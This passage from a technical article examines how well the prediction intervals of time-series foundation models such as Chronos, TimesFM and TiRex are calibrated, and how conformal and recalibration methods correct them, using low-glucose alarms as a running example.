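Rank histograms also work for whole paths. The evaluator reduces each path to one number, such as its lowest reading, and finds the rank of the real path among, say, 99 sampled ones. Over many hours, the ranks should be spread evenly. If the model samples the steps too independently, its paths have too many chances to dip, so their lowest readings are too low and the real path ranks too high too often. Other numbers can reveal other faults. If the number is the path's average rank over the twelve steps, too much independence produces a U-shaped histogram, because real paths tend to stay high or low throughout while the highs and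 lows of sampled paths average out. A histogram can't show faults in whatever its number leaves out, so a flat one doesn't prove that the joint distribution is right.

### The harmful tail, subgroups and rare conditions

A low-glucose alarm depends on the lower quantiles, so the evaluator should count readings below the 0.05 or 0.01 quantile separately from readings above the upper quantiles. Averages over many quantile levels give the tail little weight, and absolute errors look small there. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measured an average error for Chronos-2 of 0.102 at the median and 0.010 at the 0.01 quantile. The error at the 0.01 quantile is as large as the probability itself, so dangerous readings could be twice as common as forecast.

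Testing a forecaster only on the hours when glucose went low makes even a perfect forecaster look bad. Suppose the correct 90% interval is 75 to 125 mg/dL. No reading below 70 falls inside it, and a forecaster that always predicted a low would look better on those hours. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Evaluators can avoid it by selecting hours using what was known when the forecast was made, such as a recent insulin dose or a high predicted risk of a low. They can also focus on low values without selecting hours by using the *threshold-weighted* CRPS, which Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proposed in 2011. For the alarm, it would use the same integral as the ordinary CRPS but only up to x = 70. The score stays proper, and differences between forecasts above 70 don't affect it.

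Intervals can have good average coverage but poor coverage for one group, as the dropout intervals in the jet-engine comparison did during takeoff. If coverage is 91% for 95% of forecasts and 71% for the other 5%, perhaps those for very young children, overall coverage is 90%. A test of 200 independent forecasts would include about ten from the small group. Even at 71% coverage, there is a 17% chance that ten forecasts include at most one miss, which is about what 90% coverage would produce.

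Checking each group separately brings back the problem of many tests. With 20 independent groups and a 5% threshold, perfectly calibrated intervals fail at least one test 64% of the time, so the evaluator should name the important groups before looking at the results and use a stricter threshold for each. Someone choosing a forecaster for one patient also needs to know how much coverage varies between patients, which means computing coverage for each patient rather than from the pooled readings.

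Checking intervals in rare conditions is mostly a problem of collecting enough data. If the hour after a large insulin dose makes up one hour in a hundred, 200 independent examples require about 20,000 hours of records, or 833 days of wear. The records have to come from many wearers, and preferably from periods without an active alarm, since a wearer who eats after a warning changes the outcome used to judge the forecast. The evaluator may also have to seek out these hours and report their coverage separately, because at 1% of the total they can't move the overall figure by more than one percentage point.

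## How well calibrated are current forecasting models?

Averaged over many datasets, the 80% intervals of the leading time-series foundation models contain about 74% to 84% of outcomes. They can do much worse on particular kinds of data. In one test, a strong model's coverage ranged from 58% to 92%, depending on the type of series. Two broad studies have measured calibration directly, and their numbers largely agree, although one sounds reassuring and the other reads as a warning.

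### Five models on six datasets

Adler and colleagues tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong, which all output quantiles, against two baselines fitted to each dataset, ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS. The data were hourly counts of online reviews, daily shop sales, daily crime reports in New York, monthly US patent filings, glucose readings from 16 people and heart rates from six people meditating. Each forecast covered 64 steps, or more than five hours of glucose readings and about a minute of heart rate.

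The table shows the probabilistic calibration error, pooled over all 64 steps, and the width of the prediction intervals relative to the width of the same intervals in the recorded values.

| Dataset | Error, five pretrained models | Error, N-BEATS | Error, ARIMA | Relative width, pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 | 0.18–0.25 |
| Shop sales | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 | 0.23–0.26 |
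| Crime | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.25–0.29 |
| Glucose | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 | 0.76–1.00 |
| Heart rate | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 | 0.50–0.72 |
| Patents | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 | 0.09–0.11 |

Apart from patents, the pretrained models' calibration errors were close to or below 5 percentage points. Their intervals were not consistently too narrow or too wide, although YingLong's heart-rate intervals contained on average about 10 percentage points fewer outcomes than they should have. On patents, every model was overconfident. Chronos-Bolt had a calibration error of 17.6 percentage points, but its central intervals covered only 3 points too little on average, so the error came mostly from forecasts centred too high or too low rather than from intervals that were too narrow.

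The glucose result is less useful than it looks because four of the five models gave intervals 91% to 100% as wide as those in the recorded values. Over five hours, they were hardly sharper than a forecaster that always gives the wearer's usual range. Forecasts for the first hour, which an alarm would use, are probably better, since both accuracy and calibration got worse further ahead, but the table's averages don't show that hour separately.

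The comparison with ARIMA also deserves less weight than it gets. Adler and colleagues ran all the models on pure random noise, where a fitted ARIMA model should be nearly perfect. Its intervals were twice as wide as they should have been and covered 24 percentage points too many outcomes on average. Doubling the width of correct normal intervals would add about 25 points of coverage, so the likely cause is a mistake in how the test computed ARIMA's quantiles. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) ran ARIMA from the same software library on simulated series in *Foundation or Formula?*, and the model's 80% intervals covered 79.4% of outcomes.

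### Output heads and long forecasts

Adler and colleagues also tested whether a different output head would improve calibration. They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained new heads on the same data: a quantile head as a control, and heads that output a normal distribution, a Student-t distribution or a mixture of four families. The quantile, Student-t and mixture heads had very similar errors. The normal head was worse on most datasets, and its intervals were consistently too wide.

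The normal distribution may be too inflexible. Suppose the real errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces occasional large errors. The best-fitting normal distribution matches the variance, which those large errors inflate. Its 40% interval then covers 57% of outcomes and its 80% interval covers 89%, but its 99% interval covers only 97.9%. Outcomes would cross a safety limit far from the forecast more often than the model predicts, even though a check of the central intervals would find them too wide.

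In Adler and colleagues' 256-step forecasts, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 were all overconfident, especially when they forecast in shorter blocks. Feeding back random draws worked better than branching by quantile. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the coverage of central intervals was often more than 15 percentage points too low. TiRex and YingLong can forecast all 256 steps without feeding anything back, and tended to be better calibrated than the models that can't. The heart-rate and patent series were too short for this test.

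### Fourteen models, step by step

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested 14 models in November 2026 on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval. It reports the pooled error, the error by step, the error at the worst step and the quantile-conditioned error. Eight of the models scored as follows, averaged over the datasets:

| Model | Pooled | By step | Worst step | Quantile-conditioned |
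|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.149 | 0.116 |
| Moirai-Large (version 1.1) | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.158 | 0.123 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.149 | 0.120 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.154 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.165 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.171 | 0.125 |
| Original Chronos (base) | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.194 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.241 | 0.196 |

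The error by step was on average 40% larger than the pooled error, and it was larger in 98% of model-dataset combinations. Calibration was also worse for longer forecasts. On 21 datasets with three forecast lengths, the error by step averaged 0.073 for forecasts of about 49 steps and 0.144 for those of about 737 steps.

Sundial was the worst model by a wide margin, with 80% intervals that covered only 40% of outcomes. If its errors are roughly normal, the intervals were about two-fifths as wide as they should have been. Drawing 500 paths instead of 20 lowered its pooled error only from 0.149 to 0.142, so the problem is the model, not the sampling. In a separate test of extreme levels, about 16% of outcomes fell below its 0.01 quantile. Sundial generates complete paths, so event probabilities can be estimated directly from them, but paths this tightly bunched would miss many crossings of a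 distant limit.

Most models had further errors that depended on the predicted value. The air-pollution forecasts mentioned earlier came from the small Moirai model. When it predicted peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile. When the small version of the original Chronos predicted traffic congestion, 29% of speeds were above its 0.9 quantile, compared with 4% when it predicted fast traffic. The forecasts of peaks and congestion were too extreme, with real values closer to the ordinary range than predicted.

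In an alarm system, this fault mostly causes false alarms. A glucose forecaster with the same fault would predict lows that are too low and overstate the risk near the limit. But the benchmark's estimate of the conditional error can miss the opposite, more dangerous fault, in which the model understates the risk when it predicts a low, so its results are not evidence that this fault is rare.

### Why one study reassures and the other warns

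The two studies report similar pooled errors. TiRex averages 0.056 over the six datasets of Adler and colleagues and 0.050 in the November benchmark, while Chronos-Bolt averages 0.058 and 0.051. Adler and colleagues describe their result as good calibration with one difficult dataset. In the November benchmark, removing the averaging that makes the error look small raises TiRex's error from 0.050 to 0.080 and then to 0.116.

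Some of that 40% increase is noise, so it overstates how much pooling hides. The error by step takes an absolute value at every step, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error by step of about 0.048 with 50 independent forecasts per step, and about 0.015 with 500. Most of the datasets have at least 200 forecasts. The faults are still real. Differences between steps were larger than chance would produce in 82% of the combinations the benchmark could test, and the figure for errors that depend on the predicted value was 65%.

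Calibration results also depend on which models and data are tested. Adler and colleagues tested only quantile models and left out Sundial and the original Chronos, which have the most alarming figures in the benchmark. They also compared the models with weak baselines and with image and text models, which are often overconfident, but neither comparison shows whether the intervals are good enough to act on.

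The deciles of a good quantile model are probably off by about 5 points on average, by more at a given step, and possibly by 15 at the worst step of a forecast. Calibration depends much more on the data than on the choice among the best models. TiRex, Moirai-Large and Chronos-Bolt differ by less than 0.003 in pooled error, and the standard error of each figure is more than twice that. TiRex's error, however, was 0.012 on reviews and 0.192 on patents. A few hundred forecasts from the actual machine or patient group, checked at the step and on the side that the decision depends on, would be better evidence than either study.

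### Coverage of the 2026 models

Developers of newer models have begun to publish coverage figures. Meyer and colleagues report that t0-alpha's 80% intervals covered 78.4% of outcomes across GIFT-Eval and its 50% intervals covered 47.8%, so both were slightly too narrow. PathFM's 90% intervals covered 86.5% of outcomes with 512 sampled paths. *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) compares ApolloPFN with TabPFN-TS on electricity prices, solar power and air quality. TabPFN-TS more often covered too few outcomes, especially with its narrower intervals, but the two models' 80% intervals were about equally well calibrated.

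Public benchmarks may make these models look better than they are. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a count in which only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate foundation models had never appeared in any model's training data. To avoid this overlap, they simulated 7,200 new series from nine known processes. In 12-step forecasts, the 80% intervals from TimesFM-3, one of the models they tested, covered 81.4% of outcomes on average. But coverage ranged from 58.3% to 92.1% across the 36 combinations of process and series length, with a typical deviation of 4.7 points.

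Two other tests used real data. In the t0 report, the company Macrocosm forecast hourly electricity prices in Texas a day ahead, from January 2024 to May 2026. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of electricity load, wind power and shop sales. The table gives the coverage of 80% intervals in all three tests.

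| Model | Simulated series | Texas prices | Load, wind power and sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 81.4% | 82% | 71–83% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 81.2% | 81% | – |
| Chronos-2 | 78.9% | 75% | 69–77% |
| TiRex | 84.2% | – | – |
| TiRex-2 | – | 76% | 71–84% |
| t0 | – | 74–75% | 70–82% |
| CITRAS-FM | – | – | 46–67% |

Chronos-2's coverage was below 80% in all three tests, as it was in the smaller comparison by Meyer and colleagues. On electricity load, every model covered 71% or less. No model was reliable everywhere, not even TimesFM-3, which had the best average record.

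In the Texas price data, Macrocosm found that the t0 models' intervals contained some price peaks but missed the extreme spikes. Those hours cost a buyer the most, and an average coverage of 75% doesn't show that the intervals missed them.

### Tails, whole paths and changed conditions

Almost all of these figures concern the range from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile. Adler and colleagues tested the tails only at those two levels, and they suggest that later work go as far as 0.001 and 0.999. The November benchmark tested the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles, but only for four models. Nobody has published broad evidence on whether events that these models give a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, which an alarm for a severe low would need.

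None of these studies measured simultaneous coverage, which is how often a whole path stays inside its band. They checked each step separately, and the November benchmark lists joint calibration over time as future work. The path scores in fps-bench rank models against each other but don't measure simultaneous coverage.

Evidence about calibration under changing conditions is thin, and the results depend on when the change happens. In one of Ebrahim and colleagues' processes, the level of the series jumps by ten times the usual noise partway through the history. TimesFM-3 adapted well. Its 80% intervals covered 83% to 89% of later outcomes and were about half as wide as those of the classical methods, which covered at least 96%. These results don't apply to jumps that come after the forecast, which no method can foresee.

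Changes in an input are harder to notice. Many forecasters now accept known future inputs, such as a planned meal or tomorrow's weather forecast. Choi and colleagues simulated an input that was informative throughout the history, then replaced its future values with an unrelated series. Chronos-2's average error rose to 1.26, compared with 0.80 without the input. When the input had been equally useless in the history, the model ignored it and the error stayed at 0.80. For four of the five models, the intervals were also narrower and covered fewer outcomes after the informative history than after the useless one, so those models were more confident when the input had just stopped being reliable. A classical model fitted to the same data made a similar error, which suggests that the problem comes from relying on the history and isn't specific to neural networks.

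An input that is correct on average can also make the intervals badly calibrated. On the load, wind and sales data, Choi and colleagues had each model first forecast the input, such as wind speed, and then use the median of that forecast as if it were the known value. Coverage of the 80% intervals fell to between 26% and 61%. On wind power, the central forecasts became more accurate for every model even as coverage fell, so a user who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Passing 100 sampled input paths instead of the median raised coverage to between 43% and 80%, because the forecast then included the uncertainty about the input.

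## Can badly calibrated intervals be corrected after training?

A user who finds that a pretrained model's intervals are too narrow usually can't retrain the model, but can compare its past forecasts with what happened and adjust later intervals accordingly. This works well for errors that are always present, but much less well for errors that occur only in some situations, such as after a large insulin dose.

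### Relabelling the quantile levels

The simplest correction keeps the model's values and changes the levels attached to them. Suppose 10% of past glucose readings fell below a model's stated 0.05 quantile, and 5% fell below its stated 0.02 quantile. A user who wants a value with 5% of readings below it can take the one that the model labels 0.02. In general, the user estimates a non-decreasing function g from past forecasts and replaces each quantile Q(τ) with

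Q_new(τ) = Q(g(τ)).

To find g, let p̄(t) be the share of past outcomes at or below Q(t), counted over all steps of the forecast. Then g(τ) is the smallest level t at which p̄(t) reaches τ. In the example, p̄(0.02) is 0.05, so g(0.05) is 0.02. *Isotonic recalibration* estimates p̄ by fitting a non-decreasing curve to the record. Because g never decreases, the corrected quantiles stay in order.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tests this correction on 14 models and 42 dataset configurations. It fits g on the earliest 20% of the forecasts and evaluates it on the later ones. The correction reduced the pooled error by 37%, the per-step error by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%. For example, Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic data from Seattle covered 77% of the later outcomes before the correction and 91% after it.

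Recalibration mostly helped models that were badly calibrated to begin with. Pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Sundial, TimesFM 2.5 and the original Chronos, and by 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. Moirai-Large's error by step changed by just 0.5%. The error by step improved in only 62% of model-dataset combinations, so recalibrating a good model without checking the result has a fair chance of making it slightly worse.

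Fitting g on data from random dates cut the pooled error by 67%, compared with 37% when the data came from the earliest dates. Nobody can calibrate on future outcomes, so the difference is roughly the effect of conditions changing over time.

Relabelling also can't produce values the model doesn't output. If a model outputs deciles and its 0.1 quantile is too high, g gives a level below 0.1 and the user has to extrapolate. The November benchmark compared isotonic recalibration with three other ways to estimate the same curve. All four methods were almost equally good at the fitted levels and differed mainly in the tails, where *Platt scaling*, which fits a smooth curve with very few parameters, did best.

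### Errors that one relabelling cannot remove

The gap between the pooled error and the error by step grew by 24% after recalibration. A theorem in the same paper explains why the gap is so hard to close. A single function g moves the coverage of every step in the same direction, so if some steps cover too much and others too little, any change that improves one group worsens the other or, at best, leaves it unchanged.

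To prove this, let S⁺ be the total over-coverage, at one quantile level, of the steps that cover too much, and S⁻ the total under-coverage of the others. Raising the level leaves every over-covering step at least as far off as before, so the total error is at least S⁺. Similarly, lowering the level leaves a total error of at least S⁻. With H steps, the error by step is therefore at least min(S⁺, S⁻)/H for any g. Averaged over the levels, this bound is exactly half of the original gap between the pooled error and the error by step.

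The forecaster from the earlier example gave ± 21.2 mg/dL at all twelve steps and had a pooled coverage of exactly 90%, so a relabelling fitted to pooled coverage would change nothing. But the first six steps cover too much by a total of about 41 percentage points, and the last six too little by about 40. Widening or narrowing all the intervals together would make one of these groups worse, so it cannot bring the average coverage error below about 40/12, or 3.3 points.

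A separate g for each step removes this limit, but each g is then learned from only one outcome per forecast. That is practical for twelve steps and a few hundred forecasts, but much less so for a horizon of 700 steps.

Errors that depend on the predicted value are harder to remove. In the air-pollution forecasts where 27% of outcomes fell below the 0.1 quantile at predicted peaks, recalibration shifted the forecasts of peaks and of clean air alike, and the extra error from conditioning on the predicted value fell only from 0.041 to 0.038. The paper constructs an artificial case in which every g that removes the pooled error raises the conditional error by almost 0.5, close to the largest increase possible. Good pooled coverage after a correction is therefore no evidence about the forecasts nearest the limit.

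### Intervals from past errors

*Conformal prediction* sets the width of an interval from the size of past errors, and under one assumption it guarantees coverage with any amount of data. The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, needs a point forecast ŷ and n past cases that the model did not train on. It works with any model, because it uses only the errors:

1. Compute the absolute error s_i = |y_i − ŷ_i| for each past case.
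2. Find k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the allowed miss rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. Let q be the k-th smallest error, and use ŷ − q to ŷ + q as the interval for the new case.

The assumption is *exchangeability*, which Sun and Yu (2022) define in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Time Series Forecasting* as every ordering of the data being equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking of the old and new errors together. It is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), and k was chosen to make this at least 1 − α.

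Suppose the errors on ten past evenings, in mg/dL, were 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 14, 19 and 31. For a 90% interval, k = ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, so q is 31. A forecast of 110 then gets an interval from 79 to 141, with a coverage of 10/11, or 91%. The plain 0.9 quantile of the ten errors is 19, and an interval of ± 19 would have a coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. Using n + 1 instead of n in the formula corrects this shortfall. With fewer than nine past errors, k is larger than n, and the only 90% interval with a guarantee is infinitely wide.

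The guarantee averages over possible calibration records as well as over new cases. With 100 past errors, a particular user's coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 points, because those errors may be unusually small or large. With 1,000, it differs by about 1 point.

### Starting from the model's own quantiles

A margin of ± 31 on every evening throws away whatever the model knows about which evenings are hard to forecast. In 2019 Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès proposed *conformalized quantile regression*, which starts from the model's own interval, L to U, and corrects its ends. The absolute error gives way to

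E_i = max(L_i − y_i, y_i − U_i).

This score is the distance by which the outcome missed the interval or, if the outcome was inside, minus the distance to the nearer endpoint. For an interval of 82 to 120, a reading of 78 scores 4 and a reading of 100 scores −18. As before, the method takes the k-th smallest score, q, and uses the interval from L − q to U + q. The new outcome falls inside this interval exactly when its score is at most q, so the same ranking argument applies.

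Suppose the ten scores for a decile model's 80% interval were −18, −15, −13, −11, −8, −6, −3, −1, 4 and 7. For 90% coverage, q is again the tenth smallest, here 7. Moving each end outward by 7 changes the interval for an evening with outer deciles of 82 and 120 to 75 to 127. The method can therefore turn an 80% interval into a 90% one without any assumption about the shape of the tails. If the model's intervals had been too wide, q would have been negative and the correction would have narrowed them.

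The two-sided score doesn't control whether misses fall above or below the interval. For a low-glucose alarm, the user can rank only L_i − y_i and allow a 5% miss rate, which requires at least 19 past cases.

The correction still adds the same 7 mg/dL to each side of the interval every evening. If the model's interval is far too narrow after a large insulin dose and a little too wide on quiet nights, the correction averages over the two, much as relabelling does.

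### Why time series break the assumption

A week of forecast errors is not exchangeable: shuffling them would change the pattern, because errors five minutes apart are alike and large ones cluster. If the series is dependent but its behaviour is stable, a short record may happen to cover only a calm spell, but a long enough record will include volatile periods too. He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, prove bounds on the gap between actual and promised coverage in this case. The gap shrinks as the record grows, and one part of the bound is proportional to √(D/n), where n is the number of past scores and D is the stretch of data behind each one. D grows with the forecast horizon, so longer horizons need longer records.

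A longer record doesn't help if the series changes. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, and after calibration their standard deviation grows by half because a sensor ages or the wearer falls ill. The nominal 90% intervals will then cover only 73% of readings until someone recalibrates them.

Collecting whole series from many patients avoids part of the problem. Sun and Yu treat each series as one case, so the steps within a series can depend on each other in any way, as long as the series are exchangeable. Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for a new patient from the same clinic but a doubtful one for a patient from another country.

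### Adjusting the interval as outcomes arrive

Online methods drop the assumption and react to their own misses. In *adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the nominal miss rate α_t changes after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the nominal rate, which widens the next interval, and a hit narrows it slightly. *Bellman Conformal Inference* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the guarantee: over the first T outcomes, the average miss rate is at most α + 2/(Tγ), however the series behaves.

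With a step size of 0.005, getting that bound to within 1 percentage point of the target takes 40,000 outcomes, or 139 days of five-minute readings. A step size of 0.1 takes a week, but the intervals then change sharply in width. Starting from a miss rate of α_t = 0.1, one miss lowers the rate to 0.01 and a second lowers it to −0.08. A negative miss rate requires an infinitely wide interval, and the next nine intervals, or 45 minutes of readings, would all be infinite.

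*Conformal PID control*, a later method from Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, reduces this risk by also reacting to the accumulated error and forecasting future errors. Bellman Conformal Inference chooses the miss rate by planning a few steps ahead to keep the expected intervals short. In tests on stock and web-search data, it avoided infinite intervals under its main settings and produced substantially shorter intervals than adaptive conformal inference when the forecaster was poorly calibrated.

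*Quantile tracking* adjusts the half-width q directly:

q_{t+1} = q_t + γ(err_t − α).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 5 mg/dL, each miss widens the interval by 4.5 mg/dL on each side and each hit narrows it by 0.5. The width settles when there are nine hits for every miss. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (Huang and Qiu, 2025) derives this rule as gradient descent on the pinball loss. In the paper's own method, a small network first predicts the error quantile from the forecaster's internal features, and the online rule corrects the error left in that prediction.

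Feedback arrives later when forecasts look several steps ahead. The outcome of an hour-ahead forecast is known only an hour later, and by then the monitor has issued eleven more forecasts with the same uncorrected width. Because of this delay, Huang and Qiu's bound on the coverage error has an extra term that grows with the number of steps ahead.

### Volatility-corrected intervals

The size of a miss makes no difference in either of these update rules. A reading 2 mg/dL outside the interval has the same effect as one 60 mg/dL outside. Cho and Matteson use the size. They divide each past error by the model's own stated spread to get a standardised error e_t, then forecast the scale s_t of the next one with GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility in finance:

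s_t² = ω + a·e_{t−1}² + b·s_{t−1}².

The *volatility-corrected interval* multiplies the model's spread by the forecast of s_t and by quantiles of the standardised errors. With ω = 0.1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, an error of three times the model's spread, after a period when s was 1, gives s² = 0.1 + 1.8 + 0.7 = 2.6, which makes the next interval 61% wider. An error just outside the interval would have widened it far less.

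The comparison used 80% intervals from Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 on four series: bicycle rentals, the flow of the Colorado River, electricity demand in New York and air pollution in California. The main measure is the typical (root mean squared) gap between 80% and the coverage in each window of 100 consecutive forecasts. Even perfectly calibrated intervals with independent misses would score about 4 percentage points by chance. The table averages the results over the four series and three models. SPCI (sequential predictive conformal inference) uses a random forest to predict the next error's quantiles from recent errors.

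| Method | Overall coverage, steps 1–4 | Local coverage error, steps 1–4 | Local coverage error, steps 9–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own intervals | 78% | 8.7 points | 12.0 points |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 80% | 15.3 points | 17.1 points |
| Quantile tracking | 79% | 12.6 points | 14.0 points |
| SPCI | 76% | 14.6 points | 19.0 points |
| Volatility-corrected | 80% | 5.7 points | 9.1 points |

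Adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking reached their target overall coverage, but their local coverage was worse than that of the uncorrected intervals. This is probably because they set the width from recent errors and discard the model's own spread, which varies with the forecast. Volatility correction starts from that spread. For TimesFM 2.5 on electricity demand, it raised coverage over the first four steps from 72% to 79% by widening the intervals by 19%, while adaptive conformal inference had to widen them by 50% to reach the same coverage.

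The evidence comes from four series, and Cho and Matteson acknowledge the method's limits. GARCH forecasts drift back towards the average volatility after a few steps, so the method's advantage shrinks at longer horizons. For two of the three models, the corrected intervals on air pollution at steps 9 to 16 were no better locally than the models' own. Adaptive conformal inference was competitive at the 95% level on the river data for longer horizons.

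### Bands for the whole horizon

All of these methods correct one step at a time. To make a band that contains the whole hour at least 90% of the time, the rank formula can be applied at each of the twelve steps with a miss rate of 0.1/12 (the Bonferroni split). With n past hours, the required rank is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − 0.1/12)⌉, which is at most n only when n is at least 119. With fewer hours the guaranteed band is infinitely wide, and with exactly 119 its margin at each step is the largest past error at that step.

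A band that needs fewer past hours can be built the same way as the earlier one for sampled paths, but with real past errors in place of simulated ones, so it doesn't depend on the model's copula being right. For each past hour, divide the absolute error at each step h by σ_h, the typical error at that step in other data, and keep the largest result. If q is the k-th smallest of these numbers, the band from ŷ_h − q·σ_h to ŷ_h + q·σ_h contains every step of a new hour with probability at least 90%. Nine past hours are enough for a finite band. The band's width is the same multiple of σ_h at every step, even if errors at some steps have heavier tails than at others.

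Sun and Yu's *copula conformal prediction* relaxes this. It uses half of the calibration series to estimate the distribution of errors at each step, then converts each error in the other half to its rank within that step's distribution. It then searches for one level per step such that, in at least 90% of the second half's series, the ranks stay below their levels at every step, with a correction like the n + 1 above. Among the sets of levels that meet this condition, it chooses the one with the smallest sum to keep the regions small. The table compares it with a Bonferroni method at a 90% target.

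| Forecast | Steps | Coverage, Bonferroni | Coverage, copula | Size of copula region relative to Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car trajectories | 30 | 98.8% | 90.2% | 32% |
| Simulated drone flights | 10 | 91.6% | 90.0% | 53% |
| Daily COVID-19 cases | 50 | 95.4% | 90.5% | 67% |

The Bonferroni regions for cars covered every lane, so they were useless to a planner. The COVID-19 row had only 100 calibration series, but a Bonferroni split over 50 days needs at least 499 for 90% coverage. Using the largest of the 100 errors as the bound guarantees a miss rate of at most 1/101 per day, so guaranteed coverage over all 50 days is only about 50%. Actual coverage was much higher because errors on neighbouring days are correlated. With so few series, the copula method fell short of 90% in one of three runs.

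Both methods give the same margins whatever the conditions. TRACK-J, published by He and Yang in November 2026, adapts the margins to the conditions. It averages the squared scaled errors over the steps into one score, then takes the 90% quantile of past scores, giving more weight to those from similar conditions, such as similar weather. They compared it with a Bonferroni method on two hourly series. The table gives region size as a typical width per step, calculated from the region's volume.

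| Series | Steps | Coverage, TRACK-J | Coverage, Bonferroni | Size, TRACK-J | Size, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 3 | 90.0% | 96.5% | 127 | 152 |
| Wind power | 10 | 90.4% | 97.8% | 205 | 235 |
| Bicycle rentals | 3 | 90.2% | 92.3% | 2.35 | 2.65 |
| Bicycle rentals | 10 | 89.5% | 90.8% | 3.93 | 3.99 |

When few past cases resemble the present one, a single extreme score can inflate the region. In He and Yang's hardest simulation, the average region size over three steps was 113, while the median was 32.

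A small volume can also mislead someone who is monitoring a limit. TRACK-J's region is an ellipsoid, so it allows a large error at one step if the errors at the other steps are small. For ten steps with independent normal errors of equal spread, the 90% ellipsoid has a smaller volume than the Bonferroni band, but it extends 4.0 standard deviations from the forecast at any single step, compared with 2.6 for the band. The band would therefore give a tighter bound to an operator who needs to know how hot the machine might get at some point in the hour.

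*SPACE* (Li, Koa and Huang, 2026) builds an ellipsoidal prediction region from sampled futures. The samples for the current forecast determine the region's shape, including how the forecast's components move together, and recent errors determine its size. The method uses past errors only as far back as they still resemble the latest ones, so it uses a shorter record when conditions change. Li, Koa and Huang tested it with eight forecasting models on seven datasets, each with several variables. The same construction also applies to several future steps of one variable.

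| Method | Average distance from 90% coverage | Share of cases within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| SPACE | 0.3 points | 100% |
| MultiDimSPCI (shape from past errors) | 3.2 points | 76% |
| Copula conformal prediction | 5.7 points | 59% |

In windows of 30 forecasts, SPACE's coverage missed the target by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points. Where MultiDimSPCI's coverage was acceptable, its regions were typically smaller than SPACE's. Li and colleagues point out that recent errors can be used to adjust only the size of the region. If the sampled futures move together in the wrong way, the region has to grow to compensate.

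### What coverage leaves open

These guarantees hold on average across situations. He and Yang simulated a series whose noise depends on two inputs and divided the cases into four groups by input. Adaptive conformal inference covered 90.0% of outcomes overall, but 99.5% in the group with the least noise and 71% in the group with the most. Weighting past errors by similarity brought coverage in all four groups to between 89% and 90%. On real bicycle rental data, adaptive conformal inference covered 80% of outcomes in one group and 98% or more in the other three.

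No method can guarantee 90% coverage in every situation without further assumptions, unless its intervals are so wide that they carry no information. A particular combination of glucose level, insulin dose and time of day may never have occurred, so there are no past forecast errors for it, and a method that assumes nothing about similar cases cannot estimate the error. He and Yang assume that the error distribution changes smoothly with the conditions and that the series is stable over time. Their weighting uses only one or two inputs at once, because with more of them hardly any past case is similar. In a simulation with strongly changing noise, their intervals still covered only 79% and 84% of outcomes at the two extremes of the input.

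A forecaster with correct long-run coverage can also miss many times in a row. Huang and Qiu point out that giving infinitely wide intervals 90% of the time and empty ones the other 10% would achieve exactly 90% long-run coverage. Adaptive conformal inference eventually stops a run of misses, but slowly if the step size is small. With a step size of 0.005 and a nominal miss rate that starts at 0.1, 23 misses can occur in a row before the interval becomes infinite. With five-minute time steps, that is nearly two hours, enough for an entire low-glucose episode.

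Simultaneous coverage doesn't give the probability of a path event either. If a 90% band for the next hour reaches down to 66 mg/dL, nearly all the paths inside it may dip below 70, or almost none. If the band stays above 70, the 90% guarantee is still an average over all hours and doesn't apply to this hour in particular. Suppose lows occur in 2% of hours. A band that always stayed above 70 and failed only in those hours would have 98% simultaneous coverage, above the 90% target, but would miss every low.

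A user who needs the probability of a low can correct that probability directly. Sampled paths give a first estimate for each past hour, and isotonic regression maps each estimate to how often a low followed past hours with similar estimates. The correction needs enough lows to learn from, and when lows occur in 2% of hours, 1,000 separate hours contain only about 20 lows.

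## What happens when an alarm or a controller relies on the intervals?

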